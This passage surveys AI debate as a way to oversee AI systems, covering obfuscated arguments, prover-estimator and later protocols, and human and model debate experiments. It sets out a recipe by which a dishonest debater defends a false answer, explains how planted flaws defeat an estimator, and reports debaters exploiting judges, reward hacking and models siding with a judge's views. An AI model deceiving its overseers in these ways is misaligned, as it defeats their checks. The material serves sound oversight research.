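Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that checking the proof behind his test is much easier than factoring. Alice's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then count in his favour, even though her failure to find a factor is little evidence that none exists. The judge could also learn to distrust any argument that depends on a search nobody can carry out. They worry more about arguments without an obvious warning sign, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

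### A recipe for obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for defending an answer that may be false:

1. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help to support the answer if the judge accepted it.
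3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it.
4. Repeat the procedure many times.

If the answer is false, about half of the subclaims will be false too, which gives the debater plenty of false premises from which to argue for the answer. The debater doesn't need to know which premises are false, and may be unable to tell an opponent who asks.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were also long, and often depended on every step being right. In two examples, the honest side had used around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. Where the debaters finally disagreed, the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and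 Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even then, if 30 steps must all be right and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, the judge can be only 74% sure of the conclusion.

This problem makes the PSPACE and NEXP theorems less promising, because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater's power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what that debater has the resources to verify. But an expert can be justifiably confident without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Someone who has read widely in a language may be sure that a translation is wrong without being able to find the false step in a long defence of the translation.

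Such an expert has a kind of private information, because the judge can see every word of the translation but not the experience that makes the expert confident. Similarly, an honest debater may know that an opponent would easily find any mistake in its argument, but be unable to prove this to the judge.

### Flaws that the author planted

Alice, Bob and the judge all know what RSA-2048 is, and none of them knows its factors, so the location of the flaw isn't private information. Cross-examination doesn't help. Bob can ask copies of Alice whether a particular range contains a factor, but every copy will say no. Their answers are consistent because Alice claims that no range contains one.

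Now suppose Alice chooses two large primes, keeps them secret, and claims that their product is prime. Everyone can see the product, which determines the factors, but in practice only Alice knows them, because multiplication is easy to do and very hard to reverse here. This gives her one-sided private information. Cross-examination fails again, because copies of Alice that know the factors can all deny that the factors exist.

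If Bob shares Alice's memory, he can expose a flaw she planted more easily than one nobody can find. If he is a copy made after she chose the primes, he knows one of the factors and can show it to the judge, who checks it with a single division. If he is a copy made before she chose them, or a different model, he is no more able to find a factor than he would be with RSA-2048.

Bob could also test whether Alice can do what she says she can by giving her a number whose factors he already knows. He multiplies two secret primes and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate which ranges contain a factor of the product. If the copy says that none do, Bob can prove it wrong. But the copy may say that it doesn't know, and researchers don't have a reliable rule for when this should count against Alice. For some problems, Bob can't create a test case with a known answer. For instance, setting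 one of the puzzles that computers solve to add entries to Bitcoin's ledger gives no head start in solving it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by having one debater write out the entire argument in steps that people can judge. This is impractical if an AI system reaches an answer through learned shortcuts and the full argument would be far too long to write. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the debaters expand only part of the argument and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.

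After Alice answers the question and Bob gives his probability for the answer, each round goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She lists subclaims whose truth or falsity would settle the current claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities determines which subclaims to treat as true, and so whether they would make the current claim true. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
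5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. The game is zero-sum, and Alice also receives an initial reward that depends on how likely Bob thought her answer was.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob finds with a quick test that the number isn't prime, so he gives her answer a probability of 0. He says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be that one. He therefore gives each of Alice's ten claims a probability of 0.9, even though they can't all be true.

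For simplicity, suppose the judge can check one whole range. Alice picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low. She gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the range has no factor and loses 0.9 the one time it does, so on average she gains nothing. Bob wins the debate without knowing where the factor is, because Alice doesn't know either.

The same idea applies to code review. A reviewer may not be able to find a bug in a long program, but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If Alice can't produce tests showing that the program probably works, Bob can assign a low probability to it working.

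### Stability

Bob could use the same estimates against an honest argument. Suppose Alice makes ten true claims and needs all of them, and Bob says that exactly one is false but he doesn't know which. He gives each a probability of 0.9. Alice says that one of these probabilities is too low and gains 0.1, only slightly more than a liar's average of 0. If each claim breaks down into ten more, Bob can spread his error so that it is only 0.01 per claim at the second level and one in a million at the sixth. He moves gradually from a serious lie to nearly accurate estimates, so Alice can never catch him in a large inconsistency.

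Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors depend on one another. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The table gives ρ for a claim that depends on nine subclaims, all of them true. The last column is ρ⁶, roughly the number of debates needed for a useful training signal when arguments have six levels.

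| What the claim requires | ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| All nine subclaims are true | 9 | 530,000 |
| At least five are true | 1.8 | 34 |
| At least one is true | 1 | 1 |

The reward at stake grows by a factor of ρ in each round. An honest Alice may lose some reward early on if Bob's estimates are wrong but consistent, but when they eventually conflict with each other or with the human judgment, she gains more than she lost.

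If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she is guaranteed an average score of at least some positive amount, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If she gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that lowers her score in proportion. For example, if she answers 80% of questions correctly, she can expect at most about 80% of that amount, plus a small margin that Bob can reduce with more computing power.

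The second part doesn't require stability, so even an unstable false argument can't get past a good estimator. An unstable true argument may also lose, in which case the judge misses a right answer but doesn't accept a wrong one. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and training should encourage her to find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in 2025 with an error in the main theorem, caused by their definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun later found and corrected the error, and joined as co-authors. The corrected theorem still has two practical weaknesses. First, the bound on the size of Bob's program grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With nine subclaims this factor is about 134 million. With 99, as in a majority vote among 99 published papers, it is about 10⁸⁹. The theorem is therefore useful only when each claim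 breaks down into a few subclaims.

The other weakness is that the proof shows a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a practical way to build one. The proof starts with uniform probabilities and corrects them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Every correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy.

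### When the prover knows where the flaw is

In the example with ten ranges, Bob was safe because Alice didn't know where the factor was either. But if she planted it, she can pick the range that contains it and say that Bob's 0.9 is too high. The judge finds the factor, and Alice gains 0.9 for exposing her own false claim.

The theorem excludes this possibility by letting Bob consult Alice's program as often as he needs while he forms his estimates. Her program receives only the public question, so anything she can work out from it is available to Bob too. If Alice also has a secret file containing the factors, Bob no longer has access to everything she can work out, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

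Alice would not necessarily gain by lying. In this example she could truthfully answer that the number isn't prime, exploit Bob's ignorance in the same way, and also collect the initial reward. But that initial reward might be only a small part of her total reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest developers could tell whether training has worked by looking at Alice's average score. But a high score might show only that she knows things Bob doesn't.

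### How much of the problem does this solve?

Barnes praised the mathematics but objected that prover-estimator debate does not solve the examples in the original account of obfuscated arguments. In those examples, an honest debater has a long and delicate argument for a true answer, and the judge can't distinguish it from a dishonest one. If the protocol rejects both, the honest debater still loses.

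One reply was that this means obfuscated arguments no longer threaten *soundness*, the requirement that liars can't win with false answers, but only *completeness*, the requirement that honest debaters can win with true ones. Barnes answered that the problem had always been about completeness. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore many true ones.

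A judge who rejects too much is safer than one who accepts too much, but if most useful knowledge has no stable argument, developers can't use debate to train systems to report it. Barnes gives the example of a system that learns to translate a language without seeing translated texts. It may be good at translating but have no compact argument that a particular translation is right. But Barnes also thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

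Irving says that the guarantee requires stability, compactness, and a prover that knows how to answer the claims it makes. Without the last condition, Alice could easily make any argument look stable by rewriting it in an algebraic form that spreads each error across many claims. There would then always be plenty of independent evidence, but she might not know whether those claims were true.

Mathematical proofs are a hard case because one false step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Another proposal is to test how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't.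 A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was equally correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear.

Researchers also disagree about how much any such method can achieve. In August 2026, Irving, by then chief scientist at a new organisation, Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he suspected that superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" or others much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, and the two later discussed scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate. The theorem for prover-estimator debate can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't show that the arguments people need are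 stable or that training will reach the equilibrium it describes.

### Choosing a step without knowing where the flaw is

The October 2026 protocol from Li and colleagues works for the same stable problems but doesn't use Bob's estimates. As in the earlier example of published papers, Bob either objects that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors or picks one of her subclaims at random to debate next. In the general method, he is more likely to pick some subclaims than others.

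Suppose a pump is safe if its casing is intact and at least one of its two seals is sound. Alice says that all three parts are fine. If the pump is unsafe, either the casing is cracked or both seals are bad. Bob picks the casing half the time and each seal a quarter of the time, so he has a 1/2 chance of picking the casing if it is cracked, and a 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 chance of picking a bad seal if both are bad.

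To find these chances, Bob weights the subclaims so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Here the casing gets 1 and each seal gets 1/2. The smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition equals ρ, which is 2 in this example. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false one if the conclusion is false.

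Bob needs to know how the pump's safety depends on its parts, but he doesn't need to know the condition of any part. This makes the protocol much less vulnerable to one-sided knowledge than prover-estimator debate. Alice may know which part is broken, and may even have broken it herself, but she can't reduce Bob's chance below 1/ρ, whatever false claims she makes. The judge must still be able to inspect whatever part the debate ends on.

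The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee. In prover-estimator debate, the equilibrium is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Bob's best estimates depend on how Alice plays, so he has to adapt whenever she changes. In the new protocol, honest play is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Their guarantee also holds for every question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average over many questions.

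Neither improvement is enough for long arguments in which every step must be right. When Alice splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into two halves, ρ is only 2, so each step looks fairly stable. But there are about 1,024 steps, so Bob's chance of reaching the factor is still about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10³⁰⁸. The judge would need just as many repetitions to trust an honest argument with the same structure.

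Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of human judgments needed by protocols that use human judgment as a black box. If ρ is 4 at each step and the argument has three levels, a judge who wants to be right at least two thirds of the time must ask for at least 22 human judgments, even if the judge can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help.

### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

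An honest debater can also have a good reason to hide information. A company may want to prove that a new drug works without disclosing the molecule's structure, or an employee may want to prove they are fit for work without handing over medical records. In cryptography, the hidden data that proves such a claim is called a *witness*. A proof is *zero knowledge* if the judge learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

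*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proves that this is not possible in general when checking the claim also depends on an oracle, such as a laboratory test or a doctor's judgment. The result holds even for a much weaker requirement called *witness hiding*, under which the judge may learn something about the secret but must not be able to recover a complete witness. It also holds when the judge has plenty of time.

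The proof uses the *random oracle model*, in which the oracle's answers are random but stay the same when anyone repeats a question. One example is a table of random 0s and 1s with 2ᵐ rows and m columns. Each row stands for a molecule, each column for a test, and a 0 means the molecule passes. Alice claims that some molecule passes every test, and her secret is which one. When m is large, nobody could find such a row by searching. The judge can look up any entry, but only by naming its row, just as a laboratory can't test a molecule without having it.

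About 37% of large tables contain no row of zeros. If the table is one of these, a dishonest Alice can pick a random row, pretend that it is all zeros, and send exactly the messages an honest Alice would send if it were. The judge can distinguish this lie from a genuine proof only by looking at the chosen row. To catch such lies reliably, the judge must therefore know which row Alice has in mind, but an honest Alice keeps that row secret.

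Adding a second debater can save the judge a great deal of work, but it can't keep the secret from the judge. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge can do no more than a single judge who plays both their parts, and the proof shows that such a judge must learn the secret.

The theorem shows only that some claims have no private proof of this kind. Alice can also get around it if the laboratory digitally signs each result. She can then use standard cryptography to prove that she holds signed results showing that the molecule passes every test, without revealing the molecule or the results. The judge can check this proof quickly, without Bob or a stable argument. However, the laboratory still sees the molecule, and the judge has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.

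## Experiments in which debaters read what the judge cannot

In many experiments on AI debate, both debaters read a text that the judge can't see, and a computer program shows the judge which of their quotations really come from it. This is a simpler version of a laboratory's signature, which lets a judge trust a test result without seeing the test.

### Debates about a hidden story

The texts usually come from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test. Most of its passages are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so general knowledge is little help with the questions. Experimenters prefer the hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but got right with unlimited time. They keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater. The judge sees the question, the two answers and the debate.

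A checked quotation is hard evidence, and both debaters can quote any part of the story because both have read all of it. The experiments therefore test debate under the conditions where, according to disclosure theory, it should work best. The main obstacle is that debaters can show the judge only a small part of the story.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 professional writers argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They could open the story in that time, and clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the text.

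Some workers saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. Quotations raised accuracy, and the workers who saw them without the arguments were the most accurate.

The writers had worked separately, so neither side answered the other. To see whether rebuttals would help, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired ten writers to attack the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a larger group, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and the quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

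One question was about an alien ship that has captured some people and wants to deliver them unharmed. The right answer was that it is taking them to its masters, and the wrong one was bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a genuine line in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged, and argued that this is typical of bounty hunters. The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is true, but no quotation can prove it, just as the honest player in the digit game could not show the judge a dark spot. The best available reply was to quote a line in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the captives.

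Both experiments compared debate with a condition in which judges already had the quotations the two sides had picked out, so they measured how much the arguments helped beyond that evidence. Debate looks much better in later experiments, which compared it with conditions in which the judge had no evidence or heard from only one side.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely and recruited stronger debaters. Their 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of certified quotations. The judge could comment or ask questions after each round and decided when to end the debate, losing a few points for every extra round.

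Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which the consultant's answer had a 50% chance of being wrong. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%).

Consultants quoted more per round than two debaters did together. But in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had withheld a key passage that the judge failed to draw out by questioning. Like Shin's arbitrator, such a judge can't tell whether a silent party has nothing to show. An opponent who has read the same story largely removes this doubt, because that opponent would have quoted the passage.

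When judges got debates wrong, the honest debater had often argued badly. In 46% of these cases the honest debater failed to use an important passage, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before the honest debater could answer a lie. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters and better-trained judges to make fewer of these mistakes. They also note that dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked, in which case the judges' 84% accuracy is partly due to unskilled lying.

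They repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and found no benefit from debate. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. It was also bad at finding evidence. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

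### More persuasive models

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument. A second copy, which could not see the story, chose the version most likely to convince a judge. The debates lasted three rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time. The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions.

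| What the judge has | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

With access to the whole story, a model judge answered 92.5% of questions correctly, and people in an earlier study answered 89% of hard QuALITY questions correctly. Debate therefore brought human judges close to the accuracy of readers, but model judges remained well behind.

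Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with varying amounts of selection among drafts. They rated each debater's persuasiveness by how often it won, whichever answer it was defending. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive, but in consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. The debate result is encouraging for training, because developers can reward persuasiveness without knowing the right answers.

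However, choosing the best of 16 drafts puts much less pressure on a model than training does. The models had also already received training that encourages honesty, and some conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY partly because debaters seldom concede on it, since a long story usually contains something that seems to support the wrong answer.

In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to the error. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations, as with the missing bounty hunters.

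### How much the quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from some debates and the arguments from others to find out how much the judge depended on hard evidence. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate when the debaters could only argue, since the dishonest side could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, and adding arguments helped the dishonest side. The same pattern appeared in consultancy.

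Parrish and colleagues found that people, too, did best with quotations alone. Most of the human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mainly on quotations. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) conclude that the quotation check seems to have contributed more than the arguments. They add that such a check may be unrealistic for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

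Even when debaters can quote the story, the opponent still matters because it chooses which other parts the judge will see. A consultant can quote selectively, with no one to quote what it leaves out. The experiments therefore give more support to the claim that competition brings out evidence than to the claim that judges can tell which of two arguments is better.

Debaters in this design can invent quotations, but the program labels them as unverified. Stronger debaters invented quotations less often than weaker ones. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations, but the model judges sometimes believed unverified ones too, which made the check less useful.

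Khan and colleagues say that their findings are limited to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. The theory of cheap talk implies the same for ideal debaters. The larger judge's success without checks in the fictional-worlds experiment suggests that untrained debaters may not take advantage of this.

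These experiments may test only part of what debate is supposed to do. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate, and that human judges did no better when they could ask questions. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. They suggest that the opening statements may settle many of the QuALITY questions, leaving little for either side to gain by pointing out flaws. If one round works as well as three, the judge's success probably depends little on narrowing the dispute step by step, as the proofs about debate require.

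### Nine tasks, with and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also helps when the judge and debaters have the same information. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. The table compares debate with having the judge answer alone, without seeing any hidden text.

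| Type of task | Examples | Effect of debate on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles | Higher for every judge except the weakest |
| Nothing hidden | Mathematics, logic, science | Small gain or none for the two middle judges, and lower for the weakest and strongest |
| Nothing hidden, with pictures | University-level questions about images | No significant difference |

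The first two groups both included very difficult science questions. In one version, only the debaters could see an expert's explanation of the answer, and in the other, nobody could.

A judge who answers alone without seeing the text knows almost nothing about the story, so doing better than that judge is a weak test of debate. A stronger test is to compare debate with letting the judge read the text. All four judges were more accurate when they read it themselves than when they learned about it through a debate. Developers should give the judge the information directly when they can. Debate is useful when the text is too long for the judge or when the judge would not understand it.

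Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, though the margin on questions with pictures came from a single set of questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat when the experimenters make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, so they also tested consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with hidden text and 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. Judges usually agreed with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones.

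Whether debate or consultancy is more accurate overall therefore depends on how often the AI system is right. When judges could not see the text, they were more accurate with a consultant that chose its own answer than with an equivalent debate. But for training, catching wrong answers may matter more than average accuracy, because a judge who accepts every answer the system chooses will also reward the wrong ones.

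Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, none of which had hidden text. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In these debates, the judge was limited mainly by its ability to use a check that was already available. One of the 12 debates about common misconceptions was impossible to decide without verified information from outside the debate.

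Khan and colleagues had run similar tests without hidden text. A GPT-4 judge that heard GPT-4 debaters did worse than one answering alone on nine of ten sets of questions. A weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't benefit from GPT-4 debaters either. Khan and colleagues thought judges at the time might be too poor at weighing arguments, and recommended repeating the tests with newer models.

### When the judge can see everything

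*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in 2026, tries this with much stronger models and finds gains in some cases. The questions come from 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct.

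The judge's score, macro-F1, is the average of how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many points the critic added to this score. The last two columns cover only cases where the judge's verdict was right, and show how often it worked through the solution itself instead of summarising what it had heard.

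| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

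The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The last two differences could be due to chance.

In the pairings that benefited, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was without seeing any arguments, and the judge tested the critic's objections. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then work through the program on that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken.

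These conditions may not be the whole explanation, because the three pairings that benefited were also the most capable. The experiment also can't show which condition mattered more, since there were only five pairings, and both conditions held in three and failed in the other two.

In the successful pairings, nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message rather than from later rebuttals. The judge's final score was within about three points of the critic's. A weak judge could therefore make good use of a stronger model's assessment, but it did not become much better than that model.

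The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, and the experimenters did not train it to win, so it was more like a second reviewer than the opponent in a zero-sum debate. If the critic had a reason to raise false objections, only a judge that checked them instead of repeating them would have some protection.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges begin QuALITY debates with no view about the answer because they know nothing about the story, but they may already have views on questions about public facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs and had them judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with either two opposed AI advisers or one.

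In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, raising their accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by up to 15.2%, compared with 4.7% for sceptics. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time overall. AI judges were right 69.8% of the time by default and 78.5% when given human-like personas.

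Carro and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about AI judges in October 2026. Debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed results when weaker models judged. The full study covered 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by models. About half the people began with a true general belief about the topic, for example about whether supersonic airliners ever existed, and half began with a false one.

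The comparison between people and models is harder to interpret than the paper's title suggests, because they started at different levels of accuracy. The human judges began below the 50% that guessing would give, while most of the leading commercial models, when not told what to believe, began at about 85% or higher. A debate that merely made every judge unsure would move people up towards 50% and models down. That could explain some of the results, including a fall from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B, but not all of them, since GPT-5.2 improved.

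Starting points also affect the comparison with consultancy. People who heard a consultant started at 51.3% and finished at 48.8%. People who read a debate finished about nine points higher than that, but their change from start to finish was nearly 19 points better because they started lower.

Carro and colleagues gave models a false starting belief by writing it into the models' instructions. Of the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself the most, but its accuracy with these instructions rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%. This is a weak test of whether debate can correct a model's own mistakes, because the model may have been following its instructions to hold the belief.

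Combining several human judges' verdicts improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues took votes that gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Discussion could do harm in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up more often than one that alone held the wrong answer. But groups of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion.

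Judges' confidence was a much better guide to their accuracy in the QuALITY debates than in Carro and colleagues' study. When Khan and colleagues kept only human judgments with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of them. At the same threshold, the judges in Carro and colleagues' study were right 74% of the time. The studies covered different subjects and used different judges, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verified quotations. But judges who have only the debaters' word may be confident for worse reasons than judges who can rely on genuine evidence.

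The improvement in Carro and colleagues' study does not contradict the theory of cheap talk. Their judges may have known something relevant to the question, and nobody had trained the debaters to play optimally. Each debater also had to argue consistently with a general position, either true or false, which prevented the dishonest one from quietly moving towards the truth.

### Do sincere debaters argue better?

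In most of these experiments, a debater counts as lying when it defends the answer the dataset marks as wrong, though the model may believe that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, therefore measured models' beliefs before having them debate. They asked four models 300 questions of opinion, many of them moral dilemmas, then asked each one again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers.

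Models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. If this holds for questions of fact, a debater who knows the truth will argue for it more convincingly, which gives the judge some information that the pure theory leaves out. But when another model compared arguments side by side, it rated the ones that contradicted the writer's beliefs as higher in quality, particularly in clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards well-made arguments might therefore favour the insincere debater.

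Before some debates, the experimenters described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own and let the model choose a side. The models tended to abandon their own view and choose the side the judge seemed to favour, even though they had not been trained on verdicts. This suggests that training to win could remove the advantage they have when they argue sincerely. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure whether the judge became more accurate.

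### Conditions these experiments leave out

In every debate described in this section, both sides had access to the same evidence. No experiment gave the story to only one debater, or half of it to each. Consultancy comes closest, because only the consultant has read the story, but the consultant has no opponent. An opponent who had not read the story could challenge the consultant's reasoning but could not produce a passage the consultant had left out. The laboratory trials in which only one party knew a discrediting fact tested a similar arrangement with people. Experimenters could run the AI version with existing stories and software.

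None of these experiments allowed a forged quotation to pass as genuine. The program compares every quotation with the original text and labels any invented one as unverified. A developer who uses emails, websites or logs as evidence may not have a trustworthy original to compare them with. The results do not show how much a judge's accuracy would fall if, say, one in twenty quotations labelled as verified were forged.

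*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on QuALITY by having a model argue against itself and learn from the results. In matches against other versions of itself, the model won 31% of the time before this training and 67% after it. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Training also made consultants more persuasive, and the judge's rate of agreement with them rose from 36% to 50%. But what the debaters learned worked better than what the consultants learned on GPT-4o, a judge that had not taken part in the training.

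Carro and colleagues describe two more recent training studies. In Kenton and others (2026), debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a system exploits flaws in how developers score it. In Wells and others (2026), training against a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

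None of the experiments described here trained debaters at length against a judge that had no way to check their claims about a hidden fact. Theory predicts that debate will fail in this case, but short experiments could miss the failure because untrained debaters have had no reason to learn to lie well. In mathematics, debaters learned to exploit the judge even though it could test a doubtful step.

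## Rewards that make revealing private knowledge pay

A debater rewarded only for winning has a reason to learn whatever persuades the judge. Developers could instead reward it for handing over a document that hurts its own case, for giving a report that matches another debater's, or for making claims that later turn out to be true. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies which rules and rewards lead self-interested parties to reveal what they know.

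### The revelation principle

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays their own bid, so someone who values a painting at £1,000 might bid £800. The auctioneer could instead ask bidders for their true values and promise to work out each person's best bid for them. Nobody would then gain by lying, because the auctioneer would turn their true value into the bid they would have chosen themselves. The *revelation principle* generalises this. If a set of rules produces an outcome in equilibrium, the designer can get the same outcome by asking everyone for their private information under rules that make honesty their best choice.

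The principle means the designer doesn't have to consider every possible format, but the honest answers may still be useless. When two opposed debaters make claims that can't be checked, the equivalent honest rule is to ask them both about the seal and ignore their answers.

### What agents can hide but not fake

The revelation principle assumes that anyone can claim anything. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents who can make only certain claims, depending on what is true, and worked out when the principle still holds.

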